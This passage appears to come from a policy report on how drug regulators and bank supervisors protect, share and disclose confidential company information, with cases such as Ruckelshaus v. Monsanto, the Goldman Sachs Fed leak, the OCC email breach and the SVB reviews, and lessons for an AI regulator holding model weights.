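Drug regulators can find dangers that no single company's data would reveal. In 2004 the FDA combined data from 24 trials of nine antidepressants in children and teenagers. About 4% of the patients taking the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those taking a placebo. The FDA then told manufacturers to put a prominent warning on all antidepressants. An AI regulator that found a way around one model's safeguards would have an equally good reason to try it on other companies' models.

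A company has a stronger objection when the regulator uses its data to help a competitor. Since 1984, makers of generic drugs, which are copies of approved medicines, have been able to show that their product is equivalent to the original and rely on the FDA's conclusion that the original is safe and effective. They never see the original company's file, but they don't have to pay to repeat the trials and other research in it.

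Data exclusivity delays this saving by temporarily preventing the FDA from relying on one company's data to approve a competitor's product. The main US periods are:

- Five years for a drug with a new active ingredient. The FDA cannot accept a generic maker's application during this time, or during the first four years if the generic maker challenges a patent.
- Three years for a change to an existing drug, such as a new use, if approval depended on new clinical studies. The FDA can review a competitor's application for the same change but cannot approve it.
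- Twelve years for a biological medicine. The FDA cannot accept applications for close copies during the first four.

A company that studies its drug in children can get six more months of protection. Drugs for rare diseases get seven years of stronger protection, during which the FDA generally cannot approve the same drug for the same disease from a competitor, even one that has run its own trials. The EU's long-standing rule is eight years of data protection, followed by at least two years in which regulators can approve a generic but its maker cannot sell it.

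Data exclusivity limits how the FDA may use a company's trial data, but it doesn't determine whether the agency may disclose them. When exclusivity ends, the FDA may rely on the original company's trials to approve a generic, but it still may not show the generic maker how the original company makes the drug. Ordinary exclusivity also doesn't stop a competitor from repeating all the research itself.

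### Article 39.3 of the TRIPS agreement

Most countries must protect drug companies' test data under TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, which took effect in 1995. Article 39.3 covers undisclosed test data that a government requires before it will approve a medicine or farm chemical that uses a new chemical entity, if the data took considerable effort to produce. The government must protect the data against "unfair commercial use". It must also keep the data secret, unless disclosure is necessary to protect the public or the government has taken steps to prevent such use.

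Countries disagree about what this requires. The United States and the EU have argued that a regulator makes unfair commercial use of data if it relies on them too soon to approve a competitor's product, so countries must provide a period of exclusivity. India and other countries with large generic drug industries have argued that the article prohibits dishonest conduct, such as stealing the data, but lets regulators rely on the data they hold. The text gives some support to the second reading because it never mentions exclusivity or a number of years. But a ban on theft alone would add little to the agreement's general protection for trade secrets.

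No World Trade Organization panel has resolved the question. The United States raised it in a complaint against Argentina, but the two countries settled in 2002 without a ruling. Article 39.3 would not cover AI model weights in any case, because it applies only to medicines and farm chemicals.

### When using a secret requires compensation

*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 Supreme Court case about pesticide data, shows what a company can claim if the government uses its secrets in a way the company did not expect. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental studies that it submitted to register its pesticides. In 1978 Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) consider one company's data when judging another's application, usually if the second company paid the first. Congress also let the EPA publish much of the safety data. Monsanto sued,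 and a trial court blocked the new rules.

The Supreme Court first held that the Constitution's ban on taking private property without just compensation covered trade secrets in Monsanto's data, because Missouri, the company's home state, recognised trade secrets as property.

It then asked whether Monsanto could reasonably have expected the EPA to keep the data secret and not use them for competitors. The answer depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted each study:

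- Before October 22, 1972, the pesticide law contained no promise about how the government would use or disclose the data. Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of secrecy, so there was no taking.
- From October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978, a company could designate data as trade secrets. The law then prohibited the EPA from publishing the data or using them for another applicant without permission. Breaking that promise could be a taking.
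- From October 1, 1978, the new rules were in force. Monsanto knew how the EPA could use its data and chose to submit them in return for permission to sell pesticides. There was no taking.

The Trade Secrets Act already made unauthorised disclosure a crime before 1972, but the majority did not regard it as a promise of confidentiality. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed because she thought the Act had given Monsanto good reason to expect that the government would not publish its data.

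Finally, the Court held that the EPA's use of the data served a public purpose, because it made it easier for competitors to enter the market. Monsanto therefore could not stop the EPA from using the data, even if that use was a taking. It could only seek compensation, after first using the payment scheme in the pesticide law.

An AI developer that submitted its weights under a law with no limits on their use would be in much the same position as Monsanto before 1972. If the law promised secrecy and a later government broke the promise, the developer might have a claim for compensation.

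The Court has since narrowed the reasoning it applied to data submitted after 1978. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it explained that Monsanto had received a valuable government benefit in exchange for its data, a licence to sell dangerous chemicals, and that the ordinary right to sell raisins was not such a benefit. A developer that had to hand over its weights but did not need a licence to sell its model could therefore argue that it had received nothing in return.

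### Policing, intelligence and procurement

Both regimes let the government use supervisory information to enforce the law. The FDA's regulations let it base enforcement action on any information it holds, including information a company volunteered. Bank supervisors can send evidence of crimes to prosecutors, subject to the restrictions on customers' records described above.

Intelligence agencies face more obstacles to getting company information, but mostly for manufacturing secrets. They are outside the health department, so section 301(j) generally prevents the FDA from giving them a drug company's manufacturing process. The FDA could still give them confidential commercial information under a written agreement. In banking, the OCC's proposal would allow sharing with any federal agency, and the Right to Financial Privacy Act expressly lists intelligence work as a reason for transferring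 customers' records.

The Trade Secrets Act partly limits sharing within government. The OCC's *Federal Statutes Affecting Information Sharing* (2001) lists it among the laws that restrict transfers by federal agencies. But a valid regulation can authorize sharing that the Act would otherwise prohibit, just as it can authorize public release.

The law is least clear about using the information for procurement. Section 301(j) bans using a drug company's process for personal advantage, but this may not cover an official who uses the process to help the government negotiate a better price. Bank law has no general rule against using company information this way.

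These gaps would matter more for AI model weights, because a government that held the weights could run the model itself instead of paying the developer for access. The National Security Agency already has a role in US model testing, so the regulator may work alongside an agency that could use the model. A law that protected weights only from publication would leave that agency free to run them for its own purposes.

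EU banking law has a broader purpose limit. Supervisors may use confidential information only for listed tasks, such as checking that banks meet their legal requirements, imposing penalties and defending their decisions in court. But the duty of secrecy has an exception for cases covered by criminal law, so it does not stop the police from seeing the information in those cases.

Purpose limits are also difficult to apply to what officials remember. In a 1992 case about Spanish banks (C-67/91), the EU's Court of Justice ruled on information that the European Commission had collected for competition cases and passed to national authorities. The court held that the authorities could not use it as evidence in their own cases, but that they did not have to suffer "acute amnesia" and could take it into account when deciding whether to open an investigation. A purpose limit might work better for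 model weights than for ordinary documents, because officials cannot memorise the weights and must run them on a computer, which can record each use.

Congress can write a stricter limit, as it did in US census law, which prohibits officials from using a person's or company's answers for anything except statistics. But Congress suspended that protection during the Second World War, and in 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Treasury Department the names and addresses of Japanese Americans living in the Washington area. A later law could likewise permit uses of a developer's weights that were prohibited when the developer handed them over.

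## What has happened when insiders leaked or hackers broke in?

Confidentiality laws restrain officials who respect them or fear punishment, but they don't keep out hackers. In the past 20 years, an FDA chemist and a Federal Reserve examiner have traded shares using information they learned at work, and bank examination papers from New York have reached an investment bank. Hackers have also broken into a bank supervisor and a medicines regulator.

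### How New York Fed documents reached Goldman Sachs

Rohit Bansal was an examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (New York Fed), which examines banks on behalf of the Federal Reserve Board. He led the examination of a bank that was a client of the investment bank Goldman Sachs. In July 2014 he joined Goldman, which advised banks on mergers and regulation.

The Federal Reserve Board's *Order Regarding Cross Motions for Summary Disposition* (2021), written by an administrative law judge, refers to the client as Bank A. Bansal had signed a form that prohibited him from taking pay from Bank A for a year. Goldman's outside lawyers thought the form only stopped him from dealing with the bank directly. On his first day, Joseph Jiampietro, a managing director, asked him to join an internal call about Bank A.

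Over the next two months, Bansal gave Jiampietro confidential supervisory information (CSI) in several ways:

- By email. In August he sent parts of an unpublished Federal Reserve framework for judging how banks manage risk. He described it as "highly confidential" and asked Jiampietro not to distribute it. Three days later, Goldman used material from it in a presentation to another bank.
- By phone. On September 23, after dinner with former colleagues, Bansal told Jiampietro that Bank A's management rating would not improve. Regulators were due to meet the bank the next day. Within a minute of hanging up, Jiampietro called Bank A's chief financial officer, and they spoke for an hour. Jiampietro denied revealing the rating in that call, but the judge did not find this credible.
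- On paper. Jiampietro had a pile of documents on his desk that included examination reports and unpublished enforcement actions. He testified that Bansal had left them there and that he never read them.

Jason Gross, a friend of Bansal's who still worked at the New York Fed, gave him about 35 documents on about 20 occasions, according to BloombergQuint's *Former Goldman Sachs Banker Barred From Industry Over Fed Leak*.

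Goldman's staff appear to have noticed the leak before the New York Fed did. On September 26 Bansal circulated a confidential New York Fed analysis during an internal call, and Goldman's lawyers and compliance staff began investigating. Goldman fired Bansal and Jiampietro a week later. A Goldman partner reported the scheme to the authorities, according to the Daily Herald.

### Who paid for the Goldman leak

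Gross and Bansal each pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, a less serious crime, and avoided prison. *Ex-Fed Staffer Dodges Jail After Leaking Docs To Goldman* (Kass, 2016) describes Gross's offence as stealing government property. The Federal Reserve Board (2016) fined Goldman and found that it had lacked adequate policies and training on CSI since at least 2012. New York State's financial regulator had already imposed a larger fine.

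| Who | Main penalties |
|---|---|
| Jason Gross | Probation and community service |
| Rohit Bansal | Two years' probation, a $5,000 fine and a permanent ban from banking |
| Joseph Jiampietro | A permanent ban from banking |
| Goldman Sachs | $50 million to New York State and $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve |

New York also barred Goldman for three years from taking on new work that would require the state's permission to see CSI. Regulators could impose these penalties because they supervised Goldman. They would have had less power over a company outside banking that received the same papers.

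The case against Jiampietro lasted almost six years. The Federal Reserve Board had sought a ban and a $337,500 fine, but it announced only the ban (Federal Reserve Board, 2022), which Jiampietro accepted. The judge had found undisputed evidence of misconduct over the August framework and the September rating, but had left other questions for a hearing, including whether his conduct was dishonest or reckless enough to justify a ban.

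Jiampietro also argued that the Federal Reserve's confidentiality rule didn't apply to him. The rule referred to information that the Board had "made available", and the Board had not made the leaked papers available to anyone at Goldman. The judge disagreed because the rule also covered "any person in possession" of the information. On Jiampietro's reading, stolen papers would have had less protection than papers the Board had chosen to share. A law on AI model weights could avoid this argument by expressly covering copies obtained without permission.

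### Officials who traded on what they knew

An official can misuse a secret without passing it to anyone. Cheng Yi Liang had worked as an FDA chemist since 1996, in the office that assessed the quality of new drugs. His job gave him access to a password-protected database that tracked drug applications. The Justice Department's *Former FDA Chemist Sentenced to Prison in FDA Insider Trading Case* (2012) describes how he used the database for insider trading between 2006 and 2011.

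Liang checked the database for news of the FDA's review of a drug. If the news was good, he bought the company's shares, and if it was bad, he placed trades that would pay off if the price fell. He closed the trades after the FDA announced its decision. He used the accounts of relatives and acquaintances, including his son, to hide what he was doing.

Liang made profits and avoided losses totaling more than $3.7 million. He pleaded guilty to securities fraud and making false statements, and in March 2012 a judge sentenced him to five years in prison. The court also ordered him to forfeit $3.7 million.

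Section 301(j), the criminal ban on using drug companies' manufacturing secrets, would have fit this case poorly because Liang mainly exploited advance knowledge of the FDA's decisions. Prosecutors could rely on securities law because he had traded shares.

A similar case in banking involved Robert Brian Thompson, an examiner and senior manager at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. The Justice Department's *Former Senior Manager of Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond Pleads Guilty* says he used confidential information, including CSI, to make 69 trades in seven financial companies from 2020 to 2024, earning about $771,678.

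Thompson made some of his trades shortly before public announcements. The SEC (2025) alleged that he bought $678,000 of one bank's shares hours before it reported good results. He also learned that another bank would announce unexpected loan losses, and bought options that would gain value if its share price fell. He received a two-year prison sentence.

Both men had to declare their investments to their employer every year, and both lied. The requirement didn't stop the trading, but the lies gave prosecutors an additional charge. An official at an AI regulator could similarly trade on the knowledge that the regulator was about to block a listed company's new model. Securing the weights would not prevent this, because the official would not need access to them.

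### Why a regulator's plans may not count as property

Prosecutors have often treated leaks as theft. Section 641 of title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to steal property or any other "thing of value" belonging to the United States. The federal wire fraud law prohibits schemes to obtain money or property by deception. Applying either law to a leak raises the question of whether a regulator's confidential information counts as property.

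The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, considered this question in *USA v. Blaszczak* (2022). The case concerned the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs large public health insurance programmes and decides how much they pay for treatments. A CMS employee told David Blaszczak, a former colleague who had become a consultant, about planned cuts to some payments. Blaszczak passed this on to hedge funds, which bet that the share prices of affected companies would fall.

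A jury acquitted all four defendants of the usual insider trading charge but convicted them of wire fraud and taking government property. It also convicted three of them under a separate securities fraud law. The Second Circuit upheld the convictions in 2019.

The Supreme Court then decided *Kelly v. United States* (2020). New Jersey officials had caused a traffic jam by closing lanes leading to a bridge, to punish a mayor who would not endorse the governor. The Court held that they had abused their power to regulate traffic but had not tried to obtain money or property, so they had not committed fraud under federal law.

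After *Kelly*, the Justice Department changed its position in *Blaszczak* and argued that confidential government information is typically property only if it has economic value to the agency that holds it. The department asked to drop the charges that depended on the information being property.

The Second Circuit agreed by two votes to one. The majority held that the plan was neither CMS's property nor a thing of value under section 641, because the agency does not sell information and can still adopt, change or abandon its plan after a leak. Judge Richard Sullivan dissented and would have upheld the convictions.

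The ruling left some ways to prosecute leaks:

- Officials who trade on secrets, as Liang and Thompson did, can still face ordinary insider trading charges.
- Some government information does count as a thing of value. The court gave the example of the names of drug informants, because leaking them would disrupt investigations and put people in danger.
- A company's confidential information can be the company's property.

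But the Congressional Research Service's *Second Circuit Applies Supreme Court Decision* (2023) points out that no federal statute specifically targets insider trading. Prosecutors have to use more general laws, and *Blaszczak* narrowed several of them in the states the Second Circuit covers. Congress could create a new offence in response.

### A prosecution that collapsed

The change also ended a case about bank documents. Allison Aytes was a senior employee of the FDIC, which holds large banks' "living wills". These are the banks' plans for closing down in an orderly way if they fail. The FDIC's inspector general said she printed information from one bank's living will a day after hearing about a possible job at that bank. On her last day at the FDIC in September 2015, she copied living wills and other files to portable drives. The agency's monitoring software recorded the copying.

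In 2018, a jury found Aytes guilty of stealing government property, but the trial judge acquitted her the following year. The government appealed, then dropped the appeal in 2021 after Justice Department officials concluded that her case was not meaningfully different from *Blaszczak*.

This casts doubt on the theory behind the Goldman convictions. Gross admitted stealing government property in New York, where *Blaszczak* now applies. If an examiner leaked similar papers there today, prosecutors might struggle to bring the same charge.

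Model weights would be easier than a planned regulation to treat as property, because they have obvious commercial value. But section 641 protects the government's property, and might not cover a copy that still belonged to the developer. A thief could also be charged under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which makes it a crime to steal a company's trade secrets. A regulator's plan to restrict a model would be more like the CMS plan.

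### Why the OCC wants to stop mentioning criminal penalties

The OCC's current disclosure rule warns that people who misuse its non-public information may face criminal penalties under section 641. In its August 2026 proposal, the OCC gives several reasons for removing the warning:

- It may discourage banks from sharing information lawfully, or even from asking permission to share it.
- Recent court decisions make it unclear when prosecutors would use section 641 for this kind of information.
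- The Justice Department, not the OCC, decides whether to prosecute.
- The Trump administration opposes unnecessary criminal penalties, particularly for breaking regulations.

Removing the warning would not change the criminal law. The OCC could still refer cases to the Justice Department, but would expect to do so only in extraordinary circumstances. Sidley's *OCC Proposes Easing Non-Public Information Disclosure Rules and Removing Criminal Penalty References* notes that the agency would keep its civil enforcement powers and that trading on the information could still be illegal. If someone misused CSI that a bank had shared with them, Sidley expects the OCC to look closely at whether the bank had reasonable controls.

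The OCC's argument is a good one for banks. A bank employee who shows an examiner's letter to the wrong contractor has usually made a mistake, and the threat of prison may lead other employees to withhold letters that contractors need to see. The argument is weaker for people who take information for personal gain. Fines and bans deter people who want a career in banking, but would matter less to someone leaving the industry anyway.

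Prosecutors can also use the Trade Secrets Act when a federal official reveals business secrets, but not when a bank's employee or consultant does. Even a conviction may bring only probation, as in the Goldman case. To protect model weights through criminal law, a legislature would need to create an offence that covered officials, contractors and anyone who knowingly received a stolen copy, whether or not the weights were government property.

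### The breach of the OCC's email

In the largest known security failure at a bank supervisor, hackers could read emails at the OCC from May 2023 until February 2025 without the agency noticing.

The hackers got in through a service account, an account used by software instead of a person. It had administrator privileges, so it could open other people's mailboxes. In a letter to bank chief executives, the OCC (2025) said that Microsoft, which hosted the mailboxes, warned it about unusual activity on February 11, 2025. Someone was logging in to the account through a commercial virtual private network, which hides a user's location. The OCC confirmed the breach the next day and disabled the account.

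The hackers had access to more than 100 email accounts and about 150,000 emails, Banking Dive reported, citing Bloomberg's account of a draft letter to Congress. The accounts included those of senior deputy comptrollers and of staff who supervise international banks. The OCC confirmed that the hackers had accessed its own non-public information and information that banks had provided for supervision. Some of this was highly sensitive material on banks' finances.

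The OCC was slow to explain what the hackers had taken:

- February 26: it announced the incident publicly, but did not yet know its full extent.
- April 7: it classified the breach as a major incident under federal law.
- April 8: it notified Congress, which led to wide media coverage.
- April 14: it wrote to the chief executives of the banks it supervises.

Many banks learned about the breach from the media in April, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Sagalow (2025) cites. By April 14 the OCC knew which messages the hackers had accessed but was still analysing what was in them. It promised to tell each bank if it found that the hackers had accessed information about that bank. It also offered banks a list of the email domains in the stolen messages, so they could check what they had sent.

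Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* (2025) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon (BNY) had stopped sharing information with the OCC electronically without waiting for the results. Bank of America reportedly did the same. A source told Banking Dive that Citi had not stopped, because it had not been sending classified information by email.

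The banks objected to how the OCC received the information, but did not claim a right to withhold it. Carleton Goss, a former OCC lawyer, told Sagalow that the objection was not "crazy", since banks also owe confidentiality to other people. Advisers discussed alternatives including paper, flash drives and encrypted file-sharing platforms.

The OCC hired two cybersecurity companies, Mandiant and CrowdStrike, to investigate. They found no sign that the hackers had moved into its other systems. The OCC also asked both companies to check the separate systems that many banks use to send it files, and increased its oversight of the contractors who manage its email.

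Email was a particular weakness because it accumulates copies. An examiner who receives a bank's report as an attachment may forward it to several colleagues, and each mailbox then holds a copy that nobody decided to keep. Lisa Sotto, a cybersecurity lawyer, told Sagalow that the OCC should have moved some information to a more secure archive, but acknowledged that this is very difficult for an organisation that relies heavily on email. Model weights are usually far too large to email, but a regulator could guard them well and still easily leave test results, access credentials and descriptions of a model's weaknesses in mailboxes.

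### The theft of vaccine papers from the European Medicines Agency

In December 2020, while it was assessing the first covid-19 vaccines, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) announced that it had suffered a cyberattack. Pfizer and BioNTech said the attackers had accessed documents about their vaccine on an EMA server, and Moderna soon said the attackers had also accessed documents about its vaccine. The EMA still recommended the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on December 21.

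In January 2021 some of the stolen documents appeared online, including internal emails from November 2020 about the EMA's assessment of the vaccines. The EMA said the perpetrators had altered some of the correspondence before publishing it, in a way that could damage trust in vaccines.

Drug confidentiality law is mainly meant to stop competitors from copying products, but these thieves used the papers to influence public opinion. The clearest way for the EMA to expose a doctored email would be to publish the original, but the original might itself contain confidential information.

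The companies had little practical way to avoid the risk. The EMA could improve its security, but it still had to hold sensitive papers about the vaccines to assess them.

### What US bank supervisors changed in July 2026

Bank supervisors can more easily avoid taking copies, because their examiners can read many documents at the bank. On July 16, 2026, the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC announced a common approach to the most sensitive documents.

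The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* gives four examples of highly sensitive information: detailed diagrams of a bank's computer network, detailed results of penetration tests (simulated attacks that look for security holes), technical details of specific weaknesses in its systems, and plans for replacing senior staff.

Under the new approach:

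1. Examiners tell the bank at the start of an examination that it can identify information it considers highly sensitive.
2. The bank raises its concerns about particular documents.
3. The examiners discuss with the bank whether the documents qualify and, if so, decide how to protect them. They may read the documents at the bank, view them directly on the bank's systems, or accept a summary or redacted version.
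4. A bank that disagrees can take its concerns to its main federal regulator.

The agencies also promised to notify affected banks of a material compromise of CSI within 72 hours. The Federal Reserve Board's *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026) describes this as 72 hours after discovery. But under the joint statement itself, the period starts only once the agency has a reasonable basis to believe a compromise has occurred and has determined which banks it affects. Legal considerations may delay the notice further.

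This difference would have mattered in 2025. The OCC confirmed the breach in February, but in mid-April it was still working out what the emails contained. On a strict reading, the 72 hours might not have started for many banks until weeks after the OCC had shut the hackers out. A better promise would be to warn every bank that might be affected early, then send details when the agency had them.

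The approach has other limits. Examiners who have read a document at the bank may still decide, with their superiors' approval, that they need a copy for the supervisory record. The statement also creates no right that a bank could enforce in court, though a bank that believes an examiner has copied too much can complain to the agency.

Leaving documents at the bank reduces what a hacker can steal from the supervisor, but it does less to stop a dishonest insider. Bansal passed on Bank A's rating by phone and emailed a framework that was the Federal Reserve's own document. A supervisor cannot avoid holding its own opinions of banks, so it still needs to limit which staff can see them and check for unusual access.

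### Should some documents never leave the bank?

Banks have asked for more than the agencies offered. SIFMA, a trade association for banks and securities firms, published its own framework, *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026), in the same month. The framework draws on a survey of financial institutions and on industry discussions. SIFMA argues that sending files to a regulator creates extra copies and leaves the bank unable to see who reads, copies or deletes them.

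SIFMA therefore wants "firm-controlled access" to be the normal way for regulators to see most sensitive information. A regulator could read documents in an application that the bank runs, view them while a bank employee shares a screen, or visit the bank and use one of its devices. If the regulator takes a copy, SIFMA wants the two sides to agree in writing on where it will be stored, who can see it and when the regulator will return or destroy it.

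For some information, SIFMA goes further and says that banks should not provide it at all:

- plans for replacing senior staff;
- the most sensitive security information, including penetration test results, detailed network diagrams and the locations of data centres;
- legally privileged documents, though SIFMA accepts that sharing these is sometimes unavoidable.

SIFMA is right that some of these documents would be useful to a criminal. A penetration test report can describe exactly how to break into a bank, and a regulator that collected reports from many banks would be an attractive target. The agencies accept much of this, and their own list of highly sensitive information includes penetration tests, network diagrams and succession plans. They disagree with SIFMA about who should decide whether an examiner needs to see or keep such documents.

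A supervisor has several reasons to want a record. If it orders a bank to fix a security hole and the bank disputes that the hole exists, the supervisor needs evidence. Next year's examiner needs to know what the last test found to check that the bank has fixed it. A bank in serious trouble might also lose documents or have a motive to change them.

Most of these reasons require someone to preserve the document, but it doesn't have to be the supervisor. Rules could require a bank to keep an unaltered copy for a set period and produce it on demand. The supervisor could keep a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed it. This arrangement would work less well if the bank's systems failed or its staff stopped cooperating, which is when a supervisor may most need the evidence.

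None of this supports refusing to show examiners the document at all. An examiner who hears only an oral summary of a penetration test has to trust the bank's account of its own weaknesses. SIFMA's list of information to withhold includes "control discussions", although it would be hard to examine a bank's security without discussing its controls. In an appendix, SIFMA narrows the ban to security information whose exposure would pose significant operational risks.

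The case for withholding is stronger for succession plans. A supervisor needs to know that a bank could replace its chief executive quickly, but it may not need a list of candidates. An examiner might reasonably doubt that the bank has a credible candidate, though, so SIFMA goes too far in claiming that the harm from a leak outweighs any examiner's need to know. Showing the plan to one senior examiner at the bank would address most of the concern.

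Firm-controlled access also has a drawback for supervisors. SIFMA wants banks' applications to record what regulators view, which would help to trace a leak. But a bank could also use those records to see which documents an examiner kept returning to, and infer what the examiner suspected.

SIFMA's list of sensitive business information includes AI models, their data sources, and the records of how banks tested them. SIFMA does not say whether "models" includes weights. It recommends that firms control access to this information, but does not list AI models among the things banks should refuse to provide.

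## How does the public check a regulator whose files are closed?

Confidentiality rules that protect companies from competitors and thieves can also protect a regulator from criticism. When a bank fails, outsiders cannot tell whether its examiners missed the problem or saw it and did nothing, because the law keeps the examiners' files closed. The regulator usually has a large say in whether those files are released.

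Unlike drug companies, banks need permission to publish their regulator's letters, so they can rarely disclose what the regulator withholds. Both fields have other ways to show the public some of a regulator's work.

### Orders that bank supervisors must publish

Section 1818(u) of title 12 of the U.S. Code requires bank supervisors to publish their final enforcement orders. If the OCC orders a bank to improve its checks for money laundering, anyone can read what the bank has to fix. A settlement order stays confidential until the bank and the OCC have both signed it. A supervisor can delay publishing an order if it concludes in writing that publication would seriously threaten a bank's safety.

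Most supervision never reaches formal action. Examiners usually start with private findings that the bank must address. They may then draw up a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action that supervisors do not normally publish. The public therefore learns about cases in which a supervisor took formal action, but not those in which it should have and didn't.

### What the Silicon Valley Bank files showed

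Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) mainly served technology companies and their investors. It put much of its depositors' money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose. In March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion in a day, and the bank failed on March 10.

The Federal Reserve had been SVB's main federal supervisor. Seven weeks after the failure, it published a review of its own conduct, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. It also released 25 documents, most of them examination reports, ratings letters and other correspondence with the bank. Its *Silicon Valley Bank Review Supervisory Materials* page says that much of this material was confidential under the Board's rules, but that the substantial public interest outweighed the need for secrecy.

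Barr's team blamed the bank's directors and managers first. But the Federal Reserve also acknowledged that its supervisors had noticed many of the bank's weaknesses and responded slowly:

- They rated the bank's management satisfactory from 2017 to 2021, despite repeatedly noting weak risk management.
- They saw problems in 2020 and 2021 with how the bank handled interest rate risk, but did not issue a formal finding on the subject until November 2022.
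- They did not downgrade any of the bank's ratings between 2017 and August 2022.
- They spent more than seven months preparing a memorandum of understanding. The draft that the Federal Reserve released is dated March 10, 2023, the day the bank failed.

SVB had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Its depositors could not have known this. Publishing the findings earlier would have warned them, but it might also have started the run sooner.

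The Federal Reserve chose which documents to release and judged its own staff, which weakened the release as a check on it. In the Federal Reserve (2023) announcement, Barr called the review an "unflinching" self-assessment. One of the review's four conclusions was that a less assertive approach to supervision, which the Board had adopted before Barr took office, was partly to blame.

### Reviews by inspectors general

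A second account came from the Federal Reserve's inspector general, an internal watchdog independent of the officials under review. The law requires an inspector general to investigate when a bank failure costs the deposit insurance fund $50 million or more. American Banker's *SF Fed wanted to boot SVB's Becker from board before failure* put the estimated cost of SVB's failure at more than $16 billion.

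The three findings in the Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) were that supervisors' approach had not kept up with the bank's growth, that they had handled its transfer to the team for larger banks badly, and that they should have looked harder at what rising interest rates would do to its securities. According to Banking Dive, the full report said officials had missed "multiple instances" when they should have acted earlier or more strongly. The Board accepted the formal recommendations.

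The inspector general also raised a conflict of interest. SVB's chief executive, Greg Becker, sat on the board of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which supervised SVB. American Banker reported that officials there had wanted to remove him before the failure. The inspector general suggested that the Federal Reserve Board consider standards for removing such directors, while trying not to signal to the public that a bank was in decline. Secrecy can make it awkward for a supervisor to deal with its own conflicts of interest, because removing a director might reveal that the director's bank is in trouble.

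FOIA's Exemption 8 does not protect information about the bank in a report on a material loss, but other reviews may stay secret. Silvergate, a bank that served cryptocurrency companies, announced in March 2023 that it would close voluntarily and repay its depositors. The inspector general also reviewed the Federal Reserve's supervision of Silvergate, but Banking Dive reported that only an executive summary was public. The summary criticised the Federal Reserve for acting too slowly.

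The public can count on a detailed review only when a bank failure is expensive for the deposit insurance fund. A law on AI would need a different trigger for reviews, such as a serious accident or the theft of a model's weights from the regulator.

### Opening bank files after 25 years

Neither device helps the public check supervision that never led to a formal order or a costly failure. The 2026 OCC and FDIC proposals would open some of those records, but only after 25 years.

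The OCC would release a record at least 25 years old in response to a FOIA request unless an exemption applied and there was also good cause to withhold it. For example, it might redact personal details from a 30-year-old file. The OCC argues that after 25 years most of the people involved will have left their jobs, and that old criticism should reveal little about the bank's present condition. Academics and the public could use the records to judge how the OCC supervises banks.

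The FDIC would instead let banks disclose information that is at least 25 years old without asking first, unless privacy law, trade secret law or the FDIC forbids it. This is a weaker check on the regulator, because a bank has little reason to publish an embarrassing episode from its past, and a failed bank may no longer exist to publish anything.

Both agencies have asked whether 25 years is the right period. After that long, the records would be more useful to historians than to anyone trying to correct a supervisor's mistakes. Under a 25-year rule, the public would have waited until 2047 to read SVB's 2022 ratings letter. The OCC is also considering whether to combine or anonymise the data before release, which would make it harder to see how supervisors had handled a particular bank.

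### How the FDA explains an approval

Drug regulators can publish much sooner than bank supervisors because they don't risk starting a bank run. Section 355(l) of title 21 of the U.S. Code requires the FDA to publish its reviews of a drug with a new active ingredient within 30 days of approving it. The reviews include FDA scientists' assessments of the evidence, and a summary must record any disagreements among the scientists and how the agency resolved them. Before publishing, the FDA removes trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

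A doctor can learn from the FDA's published reviews, for instance, that the agency approved a drug based on one small trial, or that one of its statisticians doubted the result. Bank supervisors publish nothing comparable about a bank that passes its examination.

Section 355(l) also covers the safety and effectiveness data that the company submitted. The FDA must release these on request, unless there are "extraordinary circumstances", once any of several things has happened:

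- the company has given up trying to get the drug approved;
- the FDA has refused or withdrawn approval and the company has no appeals left;
- the FDA has decided that the product is not legally a new drug;
- the FDA has approved the first generic copy, or could approve one if a company applied.

Most of these events happen when the data are less useful for keeping competitors out of the market. But a company can still argue that its data have commercial value, for example because it might use them to develop a related drug.

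### Clinical reports in Europe

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes more of the underlying evidence. Under Policy 0070, adopted in 2014, it publishes the clinical reports in which companies describe how they ran their trials and what they found. Nobody has to request them. The policy covers medicines that the EMA recommends, medicines it rejects, and applications that companies withdraw.

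The first reports appeared in October 2016. The EMA suspended most publication at the end of 2018, while preparing to move from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit, and began resuming it in 2023.

Readers must agree not to use the reports in their own applications for approval of a medicine. The EMA therefore limits how people may use information it has made public, although it would struggle to enforce that limit against a company on another continent.

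FDA reviews show what the regulator thought of a trial. With a clinical report published by the EMA, an outside researcher can also check whether the regulator's conclusion was reasonable, though the EMA does not publish the full data on each patient.

### The FDA's rejection letters

When the FDA declines to approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter listing the problems. Until 2025, the agency generally published these letters only if it later approved the drug. Otherwise, the company decided what to tell patients and investors.

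In 2015, FDA researchers compared 61 rejection letters with the companies' public announcements. The press releases reflected only 93 of the FDA's 687 reasons for rejection, or about 14%, according to *An Incomplete Response*, a Life Science Leader column by Josh Morrison of the advocacy group 1Day Sooner. Seven of the letters reported higher death rates among treated patients, but only one of those companies mentioned this in its press release.

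The FDA cited this research in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026), which argues that such omissions could mislead patients and investors. It has published the letters in several batches:

- July 10, 2025: more than 200 letters sent between 2020 and 2024. Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*, pointed out that all of them concerned drugs the FDA had later approved, and that most were already public.
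- September 4, 2025: 89 new letters about pending or withdrawn applications. The FDA also promised to publish future letters promptly after sending them.
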